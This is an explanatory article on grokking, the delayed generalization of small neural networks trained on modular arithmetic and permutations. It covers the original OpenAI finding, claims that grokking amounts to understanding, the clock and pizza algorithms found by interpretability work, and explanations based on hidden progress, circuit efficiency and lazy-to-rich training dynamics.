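# Grokking as a candidate for machine insight and understanding

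## What grokking is and what is claimed for it

Grokking is a pattern that some neural networks, the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence, show during training. Early on, the network gets all of its practice examples right but does little better than guessing on new ones. Training continues with no visible effect for tens or even hundreds of times as long as the network took to learn the practice examples. Then its accuracy on new examples rises, often steeply, until it gets nearly all of them right. A team at OpenAI reported this in January 2022 and took the name from a science-fiction novel, where to grok something is to understand it completely.

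Since then, textbook authors, journalists and philosophers have described the late improvement as a flash of insight, or as the point where memorizing gives way to understanding. These are strong claims about a program that does arithmetic with small numbers. Judging them requires defining some terms and looking closely at what the OpenAI team did.

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through many multiplications and additions. Each connection between its units has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. Changing the weights changes the output for a given input. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to produce the right outputs.

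The search is scored by the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers and is zero for a perfect match. In gradient descent, the computer works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, moves all the weights slightly that way, and repeats. *A short introduction to Neural Networks* (2024) compares this to walking down a mountain whose height is the loss. Each repetition is one step. Accuracy is a cruder score, the share of questions on which the network's preferred answer is right. It doesn't measure how strongly the network prefers that answer over the others, so the loss can change a lot while accuracy stays the same.

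A low loss on the examples used for training proves little, because a network with enough weights can store them. Researchers therefore set aside some examples as a test set and adjust the weights using only the rest, the training set. A network generalizes when it gets the test examples right, and memorizes when it gets the training examples right in a way that does not carry over to new ones. In ordinary training, both losses fall for a while, and then the test loss rises as the network begins to memorize. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) explains that researchers typically stop training at that point. Stopping there prevents them from seeing grokking, which appears only with further training.

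Researchers often also add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little towards zero at every step. A weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it away from zero, so weight decay continually works against solutions that need many large weights.

### What the OpenAI team found

Grokking became famous through modular addition, the arithmetic people use with a clock. Five hours after 8 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. This is addition modulo 12, and any other positive whole number can replace 12. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start over, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The full addition table modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries.

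In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models, on part of such a table and tested it on the blanks, a task they compare to a Sudoku. The network had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. They tried it on twelve operations. Nine were on numbers modulo 97, including addition, subtraction and division, and three were on the different ways of reordering five objects. The network received each number as a bare symbol. The input did not show that 61 is next to 60, or even that the symbols were numbers, so any structure the network learned had to come from the equations.

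Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. For roughly the next 100,000 steps, accuracy on the other half barely improved, and the loss there rose. Accuracy on that half then began to climb and was almost perfect by about a million steps, a thousand times as many as the training half had needed.

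Quanta Magazine reports that the team discovered grokking by accident, which Alethea Power attributed to forgetfulness in a conference talk. A team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and automatic tests later flagged the unexpected accuracy.

In the famous run, the rise from the first signs of generalization to near-perfect accuracy took place between about 100,000 and a million steps, which is most of the run. It looks abrupt because the graph has a logarithmic axis, where each equal distance covers ten times as many steps as the one before. Power and colleagues chose a budget of a million steps and no weight decay for that run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Most of their other experiments used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps.

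The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. For the reorderings of five objects, with training sets of around 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one more percent of the data made the median time to generalization 40 to 50 percent longer. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together, with little delay. Weight decay cut the amount of data the network needed to generalize by more than half compared with most of the other adjustments tested.

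The networks failed to generalize on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the step budget even when trained on 95 percent of the table. Power and colleagues also planted wrong answers in the training data, and every network still reached 100 percent accuracy on its training set, including the wrong answers. Up to 1,000 wrong answers only slightly reduced the networks' ability to fill in the blanks. Evidently, a network can hold a general method and a list of exceptions at the same time.

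Later replications make the effect look real but sensitive to the random starting point and the training setup. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a simpler network on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97. It got all its training sums right by step 1,000 and passed 99 percent on the rest of the table at step 33,000. When they repeated the run from five random starting points, the delay ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps in four runs, and the fifth had still not generalized when they stopped it at 400,000. A four-layer version failed in all five runs, then succeeded in all five once they widened it, raised its learning rate and cut weight decay to a quarter.

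In Manir and Rupa's main run, test accuracy before the jump was about 20 percent. They describe this as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would be right only about 1 percent of the time. Accuracy was probably higher because their network adds its codes for the two numbers together at the start, so it cannot tell 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. About a fifth of the held-out sums are mirror images of sums in the training set, and the network can get those right from memory.

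Researchers still disagree about whether grokking requires weight decay. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) lists eight works that find it unnecessary for generalization and three that find it necessary. The OpenAI team's most famous run generalized without it. The survey also reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecular data, and concludes that no single mechanism fully explains the effect.

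### The name, and what writers have made of the jump

"Grok" comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961), where it is a Martian verb that literally means to drink. Water is scarce on Mars, and the Martians believe that a drinker and the water become part of each other. By extension, the word means "to understand so thoroughly that the observer becomes part of the observed". Havlík (2025) quotes this definition in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* Programmers had adopted the word by the 1980s. The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, reserves it for knowledge that has become part of a person's identity, and contrasts it with "zen", a similar understanding that arrives in a flash.

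To grok something is to understand it deeply, whether or not the understanding comes suddenly. Power and colleagues used the word without explaining it, and they defined grokking only as a pattern in scores, in which accuracy on held-out cases starts to climb long after the network has overfitted. Much of the later writing shifts between this pattern and the state of deep understanding that the name describes.

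In their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2025) use grokking to show "how models transition from memorization to true understanding". When test accuracy shoots up, they write, "The model seems to experience an 'aha moment'." Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, wants readers to take such changes seriously as "phase transitions from mere memorisation to understanding", by analogy with abrupt changes of state in physics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has nearly the same phrase, "qualitative shifts from memorization to understanding". In *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, the network "suddenly had a lightbulb moment". The article also quotes Richard Baraniuk of Rice University, who prefers to compare grokking to the 10,000 hours of practice that supposedly make an expert, so the same curve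 has suggested two quite different ways of learning.

### Three claims in one phrase

The phrases "aha moment" and "from memorization to understanding" conflate claims about the learning curve, the process behind it, and the network's final state.

The modest claim is only about the shape of the learning curve. A person stuck on a puzzle makes no visible progress and then has the answer, so a plot of their success over time is flat and then jumps. Test accuracy in a grokking run follows much the same pattern. The claim is true for many runs, given a suitable choice of axis.

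Comparing the process to insight is a stronger claim. Many psychologists hold that insight comes when a person starts to represent a problem in a new way, and the comparison implies that something similar happens inside the network. *TACIT* (2026) makes this kind of case for a different system, a network that gradually transforms its input into a solution. The network makes no progress for 68 percent of the transformation, and then nearly the whole solution appears within 2 percent. The paper likens the period without progress to the impasse that people report before an insight, and the sudden complete solution to the "aha", and then connects this pattern to grokking. These parallels concern timing, though, rather than a change in representation. The delay also occurs while the network is producing an answer, whereas in grokking it lasts for thousands of training steps.

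The claim about the end state is that a network that has grokked its task understands it. This claim rests on what the network now contains and can do, not on how it got there. Xiao and Zhu point to the general method that such networks contain after the jump, which works for sums that were not in the training data. Havlík thinks grokking is a problem for the view that language models are "stochastic parrots" that repeat what they have stored. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz, likewise presents grokking as a shift that is hard to explain on deflationary views of these models.

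Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. The curve can jump while the weights change steadily. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, found that most of a small network's weights drifted smoothly from one solution to the other during a sharp fall in its test loss. Many small jumps at different times can also add up to a smooth curve, and Pearce and colleagues suggest that the largest models may be grokking many things at different speeds.

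A network can reach a general solution without grokking. Pearce and colleagues trained more than a thousand small networks to tell whether the first three digits in a string of thirty 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorized the training data. With more, they memorized first and generalized later, which is grokking. With still more, training and test loss fell together as the networks learned the general solution directly, and with too much they learned nothing. If having a general solution amounts to understanding, the networks that learned it directly understand the task as well as those that grokked, so the delay has no bearing on understanding.

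A jump also doesn't guarantee understanding, even when a real reorganization lies behind it, since people have flashes of insight that turn out to be wrong. Havlík's argument relies on how clearly grokking separates a stage of applying what the network has stored from a stage of grasping the pattern. The separation is clear in the scores, and it is good evidence that something in the network changed. But a reader who doubts that networks understand anything can accept the whole curve and reply that one mechanical procedure replaced another.

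## The algorithm that grokked networks learn

Researchers know in detail which procedure replaced the memorized answers in one small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then worked out its method from its weights. The network treats each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Nanda and colleagues named this the Fourier multiplication algorithm, after Fourier analysis, the branch of mathematics that breaks signals into waves.

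The network reads three symbols (a, b and an equals sign), scores each of the 113 possible answers, and predicts the one with the highest score. An attention layer first gathers information about a and b at the position of the equals sign. Then each of 512 neurons in the next layer adds up its inputs and passes the total on only if it is positive. The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It fitted those early and got nearly all the others right after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

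### Adding by rotation

On a clock with 113 marks instead of 12, you can add 50 to 100 by moving the hand to mark 100 and then 50 marks further. The hand passes the top once and stops at 37, which is the right answer, since 150 − 113 = 37. Going round the circle subtracts the 113, so the method needs no separate subtraction step.

The network uses five circles like this, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each has a different order of numbers around the rim. On a circle with frequency k, each number sits k marks further round than the number before it, so the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, where 2π is a full turn. With k = 14, 100 sits at about 140 degrees and 50 at about 70 degrees. These angles add up to about 210 degrees, where 37 sits.

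On each circle, the computation goes like this:

1. A lookup table at the start of the network turns a into cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), the two coordinates of its point on the circle. It does the same for b.
2. The attention layer and the neurons combine these into the coordinates of the point for a + b. They rely on two identities from school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
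3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1 if c is right, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, and it is below 1 for every other c.
4. The network adds up these values over the five circles, and the total is the score for c.

Step 2 is hard because it requires multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b, and network layers mostly add. Attention can produce such products because it multiplies what it takes from each position by an attention weight, and both depend on the input numbers. Step 3 also involves products, but there the cosine and sine for c are constants that can be stored in the network's weights.

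The table shows the scores for 100 + 50 if all five circles count equally. (Nanda and colleagues fitted a separate weight to each circle.)

| Frequency k | c = 37 (correct) | c = 38 | c = 45 | c = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total (rounded) | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

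### Why one circle is not enough

On a single circle with k = 1, the correct answer 37 would score 1 and its neighbour 38 would score 0.998, so a tiny error anywhere in the network could reverse their order. The network could widen the gap by multiplying every score by a large factor, but that requires large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

Every circle has the same 113 evenly spaced points, so the right answer always has two immediate neighbours that score 0.998. The frequency only determines which numbers they are, so choosing a different one doesn't help by itself. For k = 14, the neighbours of 37 are 29 and 45. On the circle with k = 35, both are nearly opposite 37 and score −0.99. But 21 and 53 score at least 0.96 on both circles, and other circles, such as k = 52, are needed to lower their totals. Summed over all five circles, 21 and 53 are the highest-scoring wrong answers,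 with 2.59 against 5 for the correct one. The margin is then about 2.4, compared with 0.0015 on one circle.

The five frequencies depend on the network's random starting weights. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different starting weights, each used the same method but with a different set of three or four frequencies.

### The evidence that the network computes this way

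If the network stores angles, the entries in its lookup table should rise and fall in regular waves as a runs from 0 to 112. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, and in a list without a pattern, all 56 possible frequencies would contribute. In the trained network's table, only six contributed, and only five of those mattered in later layers. The neurons were also regular. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85 percent of the variation in output.

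Nanda and colleagues tested the formulas in the steps above by measuring variance explained, the share of the variation in the network's actual values that a formula reproduces. The neurons' combined output contained the coordinates of a + b that step 2 should produce, with 93 to 98 percent of the variance explained. The network also produces 113 final scores for each of 12,769 sums, or about 1.4 million numbers. Five cosines, with one fitted weight each, explained 95 percent of the variance in these scores.

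A pattern can be present in a network without affecting its output, so the team also used ablation, which means deleting part of a computation and measuring the effect on performance. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing every other component lowered it by 70 percent. That improvement is small in absolute terms, because the loss was already about 0.0000002 and the network was already getting the answers right, but it does mean that the parts outside the formula were contributing only slight interference. In a separate test, the team deleted the ten directions through which the output weights read the neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

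The ablations are strong evidence that the scores depend on these five waves and nothing else important. How the network combines the waves is harder to establish, and later work has mostly been about that.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the procedure above the clock and describe an alternative found in very similar networks. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In one version, they fixed the attention layer so that it always took equal amounts from a and b, and the network still learned the task without the convenient way to multiply.

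They explain that the network averages the two points on the circle, which gives the point halfway between them. For example, on a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all three halfway points lie on one straight line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the halfway point is closest to. The algorithm is called "pizza" because the regions around the lines look like slices. Treating the two ends of a line alike requires an absolute value, which neurons of this type compute easily, but no multiplication.

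The pizza method works poorly when the two numbers sit on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 11 and 5 add up to 4 while 1 and 7 add up to 8, but both pairs have their halfway point at the centre, where all the lines meet, so the sum can't be worked out from the halfway point. The score on each circle is |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), and the extra first factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides.

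This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the two methods apart. The score of the correct answer should depend on the difference between a and b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Their fixed-attention network behaved like a pizza network. Taking one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent. The network got 32.8 percent of sums right when they cut it down to one circle, and 91.4 percent when they kept three. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

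A pizza network would also pass the earlier ablation test, which deletes everything except the key frequencies, because the deletion averages the extra factor out to a constant and leaves the clock formula. The clock formula's 95 percent of variance explained is better evidence that Nanda and colleagues' network uses the clock, since the formula explained much less of the variance in a pizza network.

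Zhong and colleagues also varied the mix of fixed and ordinary attention in their networks. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a fairly sharp boundary, which came at a higher share in wider networks. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once.

Many networks did neither in a recognizable form. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 percent. The others had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong's group left for future study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) gives a rather different impression, describing the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including Zhong's. The bar for a "clean" circle was strict, so some of the rejected networks may have had untidy circles.

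### A dispute about reordering five objects

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of things with a reversible way of combining any two into a third. Another group is the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining means doing one reordering after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks learn the same algorithm for all finite groups.

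The idea is to replace each element with a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, with a different set for each frequency, so the Fourier multiplication algorithm is a special case. To score a candidate c, the network would multiply the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c and add up the diagonal of the result, which is largest when c is correct. In a network trained to combine reorderings of five objects, two sets of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores.

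The networks used different sets, and different numbers of them, from run to run. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished two forms of universality, the idea that different networks converge on the same solution. They found evidence for a weak form, in which all the networks use circuits from one family, and evidence against a strong form, in which they all use the same circuits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple check on whether a reordering is odd or even. Instead, they found neurons that sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all the reorderings that put object 5 in first position. A neuron receives one signal from a and one from b, and the two cancel exactly when the combined reordering belongs to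 the neuron's set. If the neuron fires, the answer is not in that set. On this account, the network works by elimination, and the 25 combinations of an object and a position together single out one reordering.

Stander and colleagues tested their theory by altering 128 trained networks. Flipping the sign of both signals did no harm, and flipping only one reduced accuracy to zero, as the theory predicts. Replacing the neurons' cut-off at zero with an absolute value lowered the loss, which the matrix account does not predict. They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits their coset theory equally well.

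Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, think both teams were right about individual neurons but vague about how the neurons work together. By their standard, anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove how accurate it is with less effort than trying every input. They trained 100 networks on the five-object task and turned the competing explanations into such proofs. The proofs based on the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0 percent accuracy. Those based on their own explanation, which combines features of both earlier accounts, guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. They guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and when the team examined those networks, many did not fit the explanation.

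Wu and colleagues point out that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. More troublingly, when they repeated the targeted breakages on a network for which the coset explanation cannot be true, the results went in the same direction as before. So an explanation can pass such tests and still be wrong.

### One template behind the variants

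McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these methods are versions of a single one. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result in arithmetic. The remainders on division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 90, because 7 × 13 = 91. If the remainders are 5 and 6, the number has to be 19. Each remainder narrows the candidates down to a set, and only one number is in both sets.

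This exact trick doesn't work modulo 113, because 113 is prime, but the circles allow a looser version. On the circle with k = 14, the numbers closest to 37 are 21, 29, 45 and 53, so a neuron that responds strongly to 37 will respond to those as well. On the circle with k = 35, the neighbours are different. Each circle gives a rough set of candidates, and only the right answer is near the middle of all of them. McCracken and colleagues call these rough sets approximate cosets. On this account, clock and pizza are two ways of building approximate cosets. Stander and colleagues' exact cosets fit the same pattern.

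The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, because each additional frequency adds a circle that rules out a large share of the remaining candidates. McCracken and colleagues found logarithmic growth in clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention. They also found that networks trained modulo 66, which is not prime, favour the frequencies that give exact remainders. No one has yet explained why a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable lookup table uses every available frequency, or why adding either a table or another layer cuts this to a handful.

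A follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), argues that clock and pizza networks are nearly the same even in their details. The team examined all the neurons that share a frequency as one unit. In a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, these neurons formed the same flat disc as in a pizza network, the shape that comes from adding the two points together. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two types were almost indistinguishable by this method. The paper concludes that the true clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

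That may be too strong. Their proof rules out the clock only if each neuron in the first layer responds to a wave in a plus a wave in b. This is a very good approximation in their networks, but it isn't exact. They also trained on 90 percent of the sums, and with that much data the delay in grokking mostly disappears, so Nanda and colleagues' network, trained on 30 percent, could differ. But the published clock network was Zhong's own, so the training conditions can't explain that case. The template of overlapping candidate sets holds whichever side is right, but it is less specific about what any given network does.

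### Multiplication, once the numbers are in the right order

Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier researchers reported that these networks use all the frequencies at once, without the sparse structure seen for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that this apparent difference came from listing the numbers in their usual order, and that the networks use the same algorithm as for addition.

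The powers of 3 modulo 113 run through every number from 1 to 112 before they repeat, starting with 3, 9, 27, 81 and 17. So any two of the numbers from 1 to 112 can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so 9 × 27 is 3⁵, which is 17. If the numbers are listed by exponent, the multiplication table modulo 113 becomes the addition table modulo 112.

Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues, with the same settings, on multiplication. It memorized its training examples by about pass 500 and generalized between passes 9,000 and 14,000. With the numbers in their usual order, none of its 512 neurons kept to a single frequency. When the numbers were listed by exponent instead, 496 neurons did, and the lookup table had four key frequencies. The pattern held for ten primes and in about 80 percent of runs from different random starting points.

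Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence is only structural and is weaker than the evidence for addition. Still, the structure is very hard to explain in any other way, because nothing in the input indicated powers of 3. Nguyen's result also shows how easily a researcher can mistake an orderly network for a messy one, which is a reason for caution about Zhong and colleagues' unexplained curves.

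### What it means to say that the network found the rule

The phrase is true of the network's answers, which are easy to check because there are only 12,769 sums. But a complete table of stored answers would pass the same check. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that matching inputs to outputs is poor evidence about the mechanism in between, and that finding the mechanism requires intervening on the system itself. Modular addition is one of the few cases where researchers have done that thoroughly. The mechanism they found is much more compact than a table, and it produced the right answers for the 70 percent of sums that the network was not trained on.

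The network's algorithm also differs from the rule most people would state for addition modulo 113, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network places the two symbols on several circles and picks the candidate that lines up best, without ever computing the ordinary sum or comparing anything with 113. It cannot apply this method to another modulus, because the frequencies and the list of 113 symbols are fixed in its weights.

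Speaking of "the" rule is also misleading, because several procedures give identical answers. Their differences show up only when the network is damaged or altered. When cut down to a single circle, for example, a pizza network fails on pairs of numbers from opposite sides of the circle, but a clock network does not. Predicting how a network will behave in those conditions requires knowing which procedure it runs, and a perfect test score isn't enough to determine that.

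Finally, a structure visible in the weights may not be part of the rule. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had six circles in its lookup table. Three of them were enough for 99.7 percent accuracy, while the other three alone gave 16.7 percent. They suspect that the weaker three formed early in training to cover the opposite-side pairs, then lost their role as weight decay pruned the network. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might read the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond was using it.

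## Gradual change inside the network before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which algorithm their network had learned, they could look for signs of it earlier in training. Much of the algorithm was in place thousands of steps before the network could do unseen sums. Most of the circuit formed during the flat part of the curve, when the network seems to be making no progress.

### Progress that the scores don't show

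The idea of looking for hidden progress is slightly older. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parity, the odd-or-even puzzle about a string of 1s and 0s that Pearce and colleagues later used. The network has to learn which digits count.

In this puzzle, finding only some of the digits that count does not improve accuracy. If three digits count, a guesser who has found two of them is still right only half the time, which is no better than chance. Most of the networks stayed at that level for a long time and then quickly reached perfect accuracy.

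Training does not seem to find the right digits by moving the weights around at random. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of the million runs did. How long a run took also depended mostly on its random starting weights, and much less on which examples it received.

Barak and colleagues argue instead that the digits that count get a slightly stronger push from the start. The push is too weak to change any answers, but it keeps pointing the same way, so the weights on those digits slowly grow larger than the rest. They proved versions of this for simplified networks, one of which has an error of at least 49 percent for nearly all the time before it succeeds. In their experiments, the largest change in any weight from its starting value grew gradually while accuracy stayed flat.

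Most of these runs used fresh examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorize and did not grok in the strict sense. They did grok when trained on small, fixed training sets with weight decay.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Barak and colleagues derived their measure from theory, while Nanda and colleagues based theirs on the finished network, which adds numbers as rotations at five key frequencies. They split the network's scores into waves, as in their ablation tests, and calculated two numbers throughout training.

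Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies are kept in its scores. It tracks how well the generalizing circuit would do on its own.

Excluded loss does the reverse. It removes only the key frequencies and measures the loss on just the training examples, which shows how well the network can still do those sums without the circuit. Memorized answers have no regular pattern, so they should be spread over all the frequencies, and removing five should hardly affect them. A low excluded loss therefore means the network is getting its training sums right from memory, and a rising one means it is coming to depend on the circuit.

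Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide the run into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and in this run each epoch was one training step.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

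The jump in test performance comes during cleanup, after the circuit has formed. In the 8,000 epochs before cleanup, the network was moving from memorizing its training sums to computing them with the circuit. Neither the training loss nor the test loss showed this change.

A working circuit doesn't help with unseen sums right away because the network adds up the scores from all its parts, including the memorized part, which produces essentially arbitrary scores for sums it has never seen. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 3 points, but the memorized part gives some wrong answer an extra 5. The network gets the sum wrong, and it still does if the lead grows to 4 and the extra shrinks to 4.5. The answer changes only when the lead is larger than the extra. Both quantities can change smoothly while the answer flips, and because the same circuit handles every sum, many answers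 flip at around the same time.

Accuracy can jump even when the network is changing gradually, but here the test loss dropped suddenly too. Some internal changes also sped up during cleanup, when the total size of the weights fell sharply and the weights quickly became concentrated on a few frequencies. Even so, cleanup lasted 4,600 epochs, a third of the time it took to finish grokking.

### What the measures leave open

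Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't predict when the jump will come. Restricted loss falls fairly smoothly, and there is no known value at which test performance has to rise sharply. They also note that the measures are specific to small networks on one task and took a lot of manual work to find.

The measures also depend on hindsight. The key frequencies vary with the random starting point, so calculating restricted loss at epoch 3,000 requires knowing which frequencies the network will be using at epoch 14,000. Nobody could use it to monitor a new run as it happens. Because restricted loss tracks only the frequencies the network ends up using, it would miss any others that grew for a while and then died out, and the path to the final circuit would look more direct than it was.

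In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that existing measures describe networks after weight decay has shrunk their weights but don't prove that networks must end up that way. In their own theory, weight decay only spaces the network's codes for the numbers evenly. Whether even spacing leads to correct answers depends on where the training examples lie in the table, because an unseen sum needs a nearby training example with the same answer. They report controlling the highest test accuracy a network could reach by choosing its training examples.

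They propose a much simpler measure, the average distance between the network's codes for consecutive numbers, such as 5 and 6. It can be calculated at any time without knowing the final circuit. They report that it changes almost in step with the test loss, so it takes little computation to follow the jump this way, but the measure gives little advance warning.

### Why the network drops its memorized answers

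By the end of memorization, the network gets every training sum right, so it isn't clear why training should change anything after that. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the change to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × P²

P is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is right, larger scores still lower the prediction loss, because they give the right answers higher probability. Larger scores generally need larger weights, which the second term penalizes, so training settles where the two effects balance.

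Now suppose the network contains two circuits that both get the training examples right, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it needs a smaller norm to produce scores of the same size. Their explanation of grokking depends on this inequality, for equal scores:

P(generalizing) < P(memorizing)

If the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, shifting weight to it lowers the total loss without spoiling any training answers. The generalizing circuit must also be slower to learn, or there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with two ready-made lookup tables whose strengths could change. When both conditions held, the simulation produced a grokking curve. When they made the generalizing table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned equally fast,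 it fell at once. The simulation shows that these two conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

#### The critical dataset size

A memorizing circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, whereas a rule that already covers an example needs no extra weight. So memorizing should take less weight than generalizing when there are very few examples, and more when there are many. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size.

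"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" used addition modulo 113 to test how the weight norm a network needs depends on the size of its training set. It trained some networks on random answers, so they could only memorize. To get networks that only generalized, it used large training sets and kept the runs in which more than 95 percent of the size of the scores came from the wave components. For a given score, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm as the training set grew, while the generalizing networks needed about the same norm whatever its size.

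The theory also predicts that a network that has already grokked will lose its general solution if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorizing is then more efficient. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table, then continued training them on subsets of different sizes. When the subset was below a threshold size, test accuracy dropped from near perfect to near zero.

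The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, which the theory also predicts, since weight decay applies equally to both circuits. Neural networks often forget old skills when they are trained on new material, but these networks forgot after examples were removed from their training data and nothing new was added.

They also looked for networks that had only partly generalized, with the two circuits about equally efficient. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, 12 to 16 percent of the table. At least six clearly ended with middling test accuracy, one of them at 83 percent. This evidence is weaker, because the theory allows such cases but doesn't require them, and the team suspects that many of these networks would have generalized fully with more training.

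Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account, because Varma and colleagues predicted it before anyone had reported it. But the account doesn't explain why generalizing circuits are slower to learn. It also relies on weight decay, and some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits in those cases. Other researchers have looked for causes that don't involve the size of the weights.

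### Late learning of features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, think the delay comes from how a network first fits its data. Under some conditions, each weight barely moves early in training, and the network behaves as if its internal features were fixed and only their mix could change. This "lazy" training can be enough to fit the training examples, even if the features suit the task badly. If training later changes the features, which is called the "rich" regime, the network can find a solution that also works on unseen cases.

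The team's simplest example uses plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network receives a list of random numbers and must output half the square of one fixed weighted sum of them. With D numbers in the list, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this, but one that learns features can need far fewer. When the number of examples is between these two amounts, the network first fits them using features poorly suited to the task and generalizes only later. The norm of its weights rises throughout training, so a falling norm can't be causing the jump.

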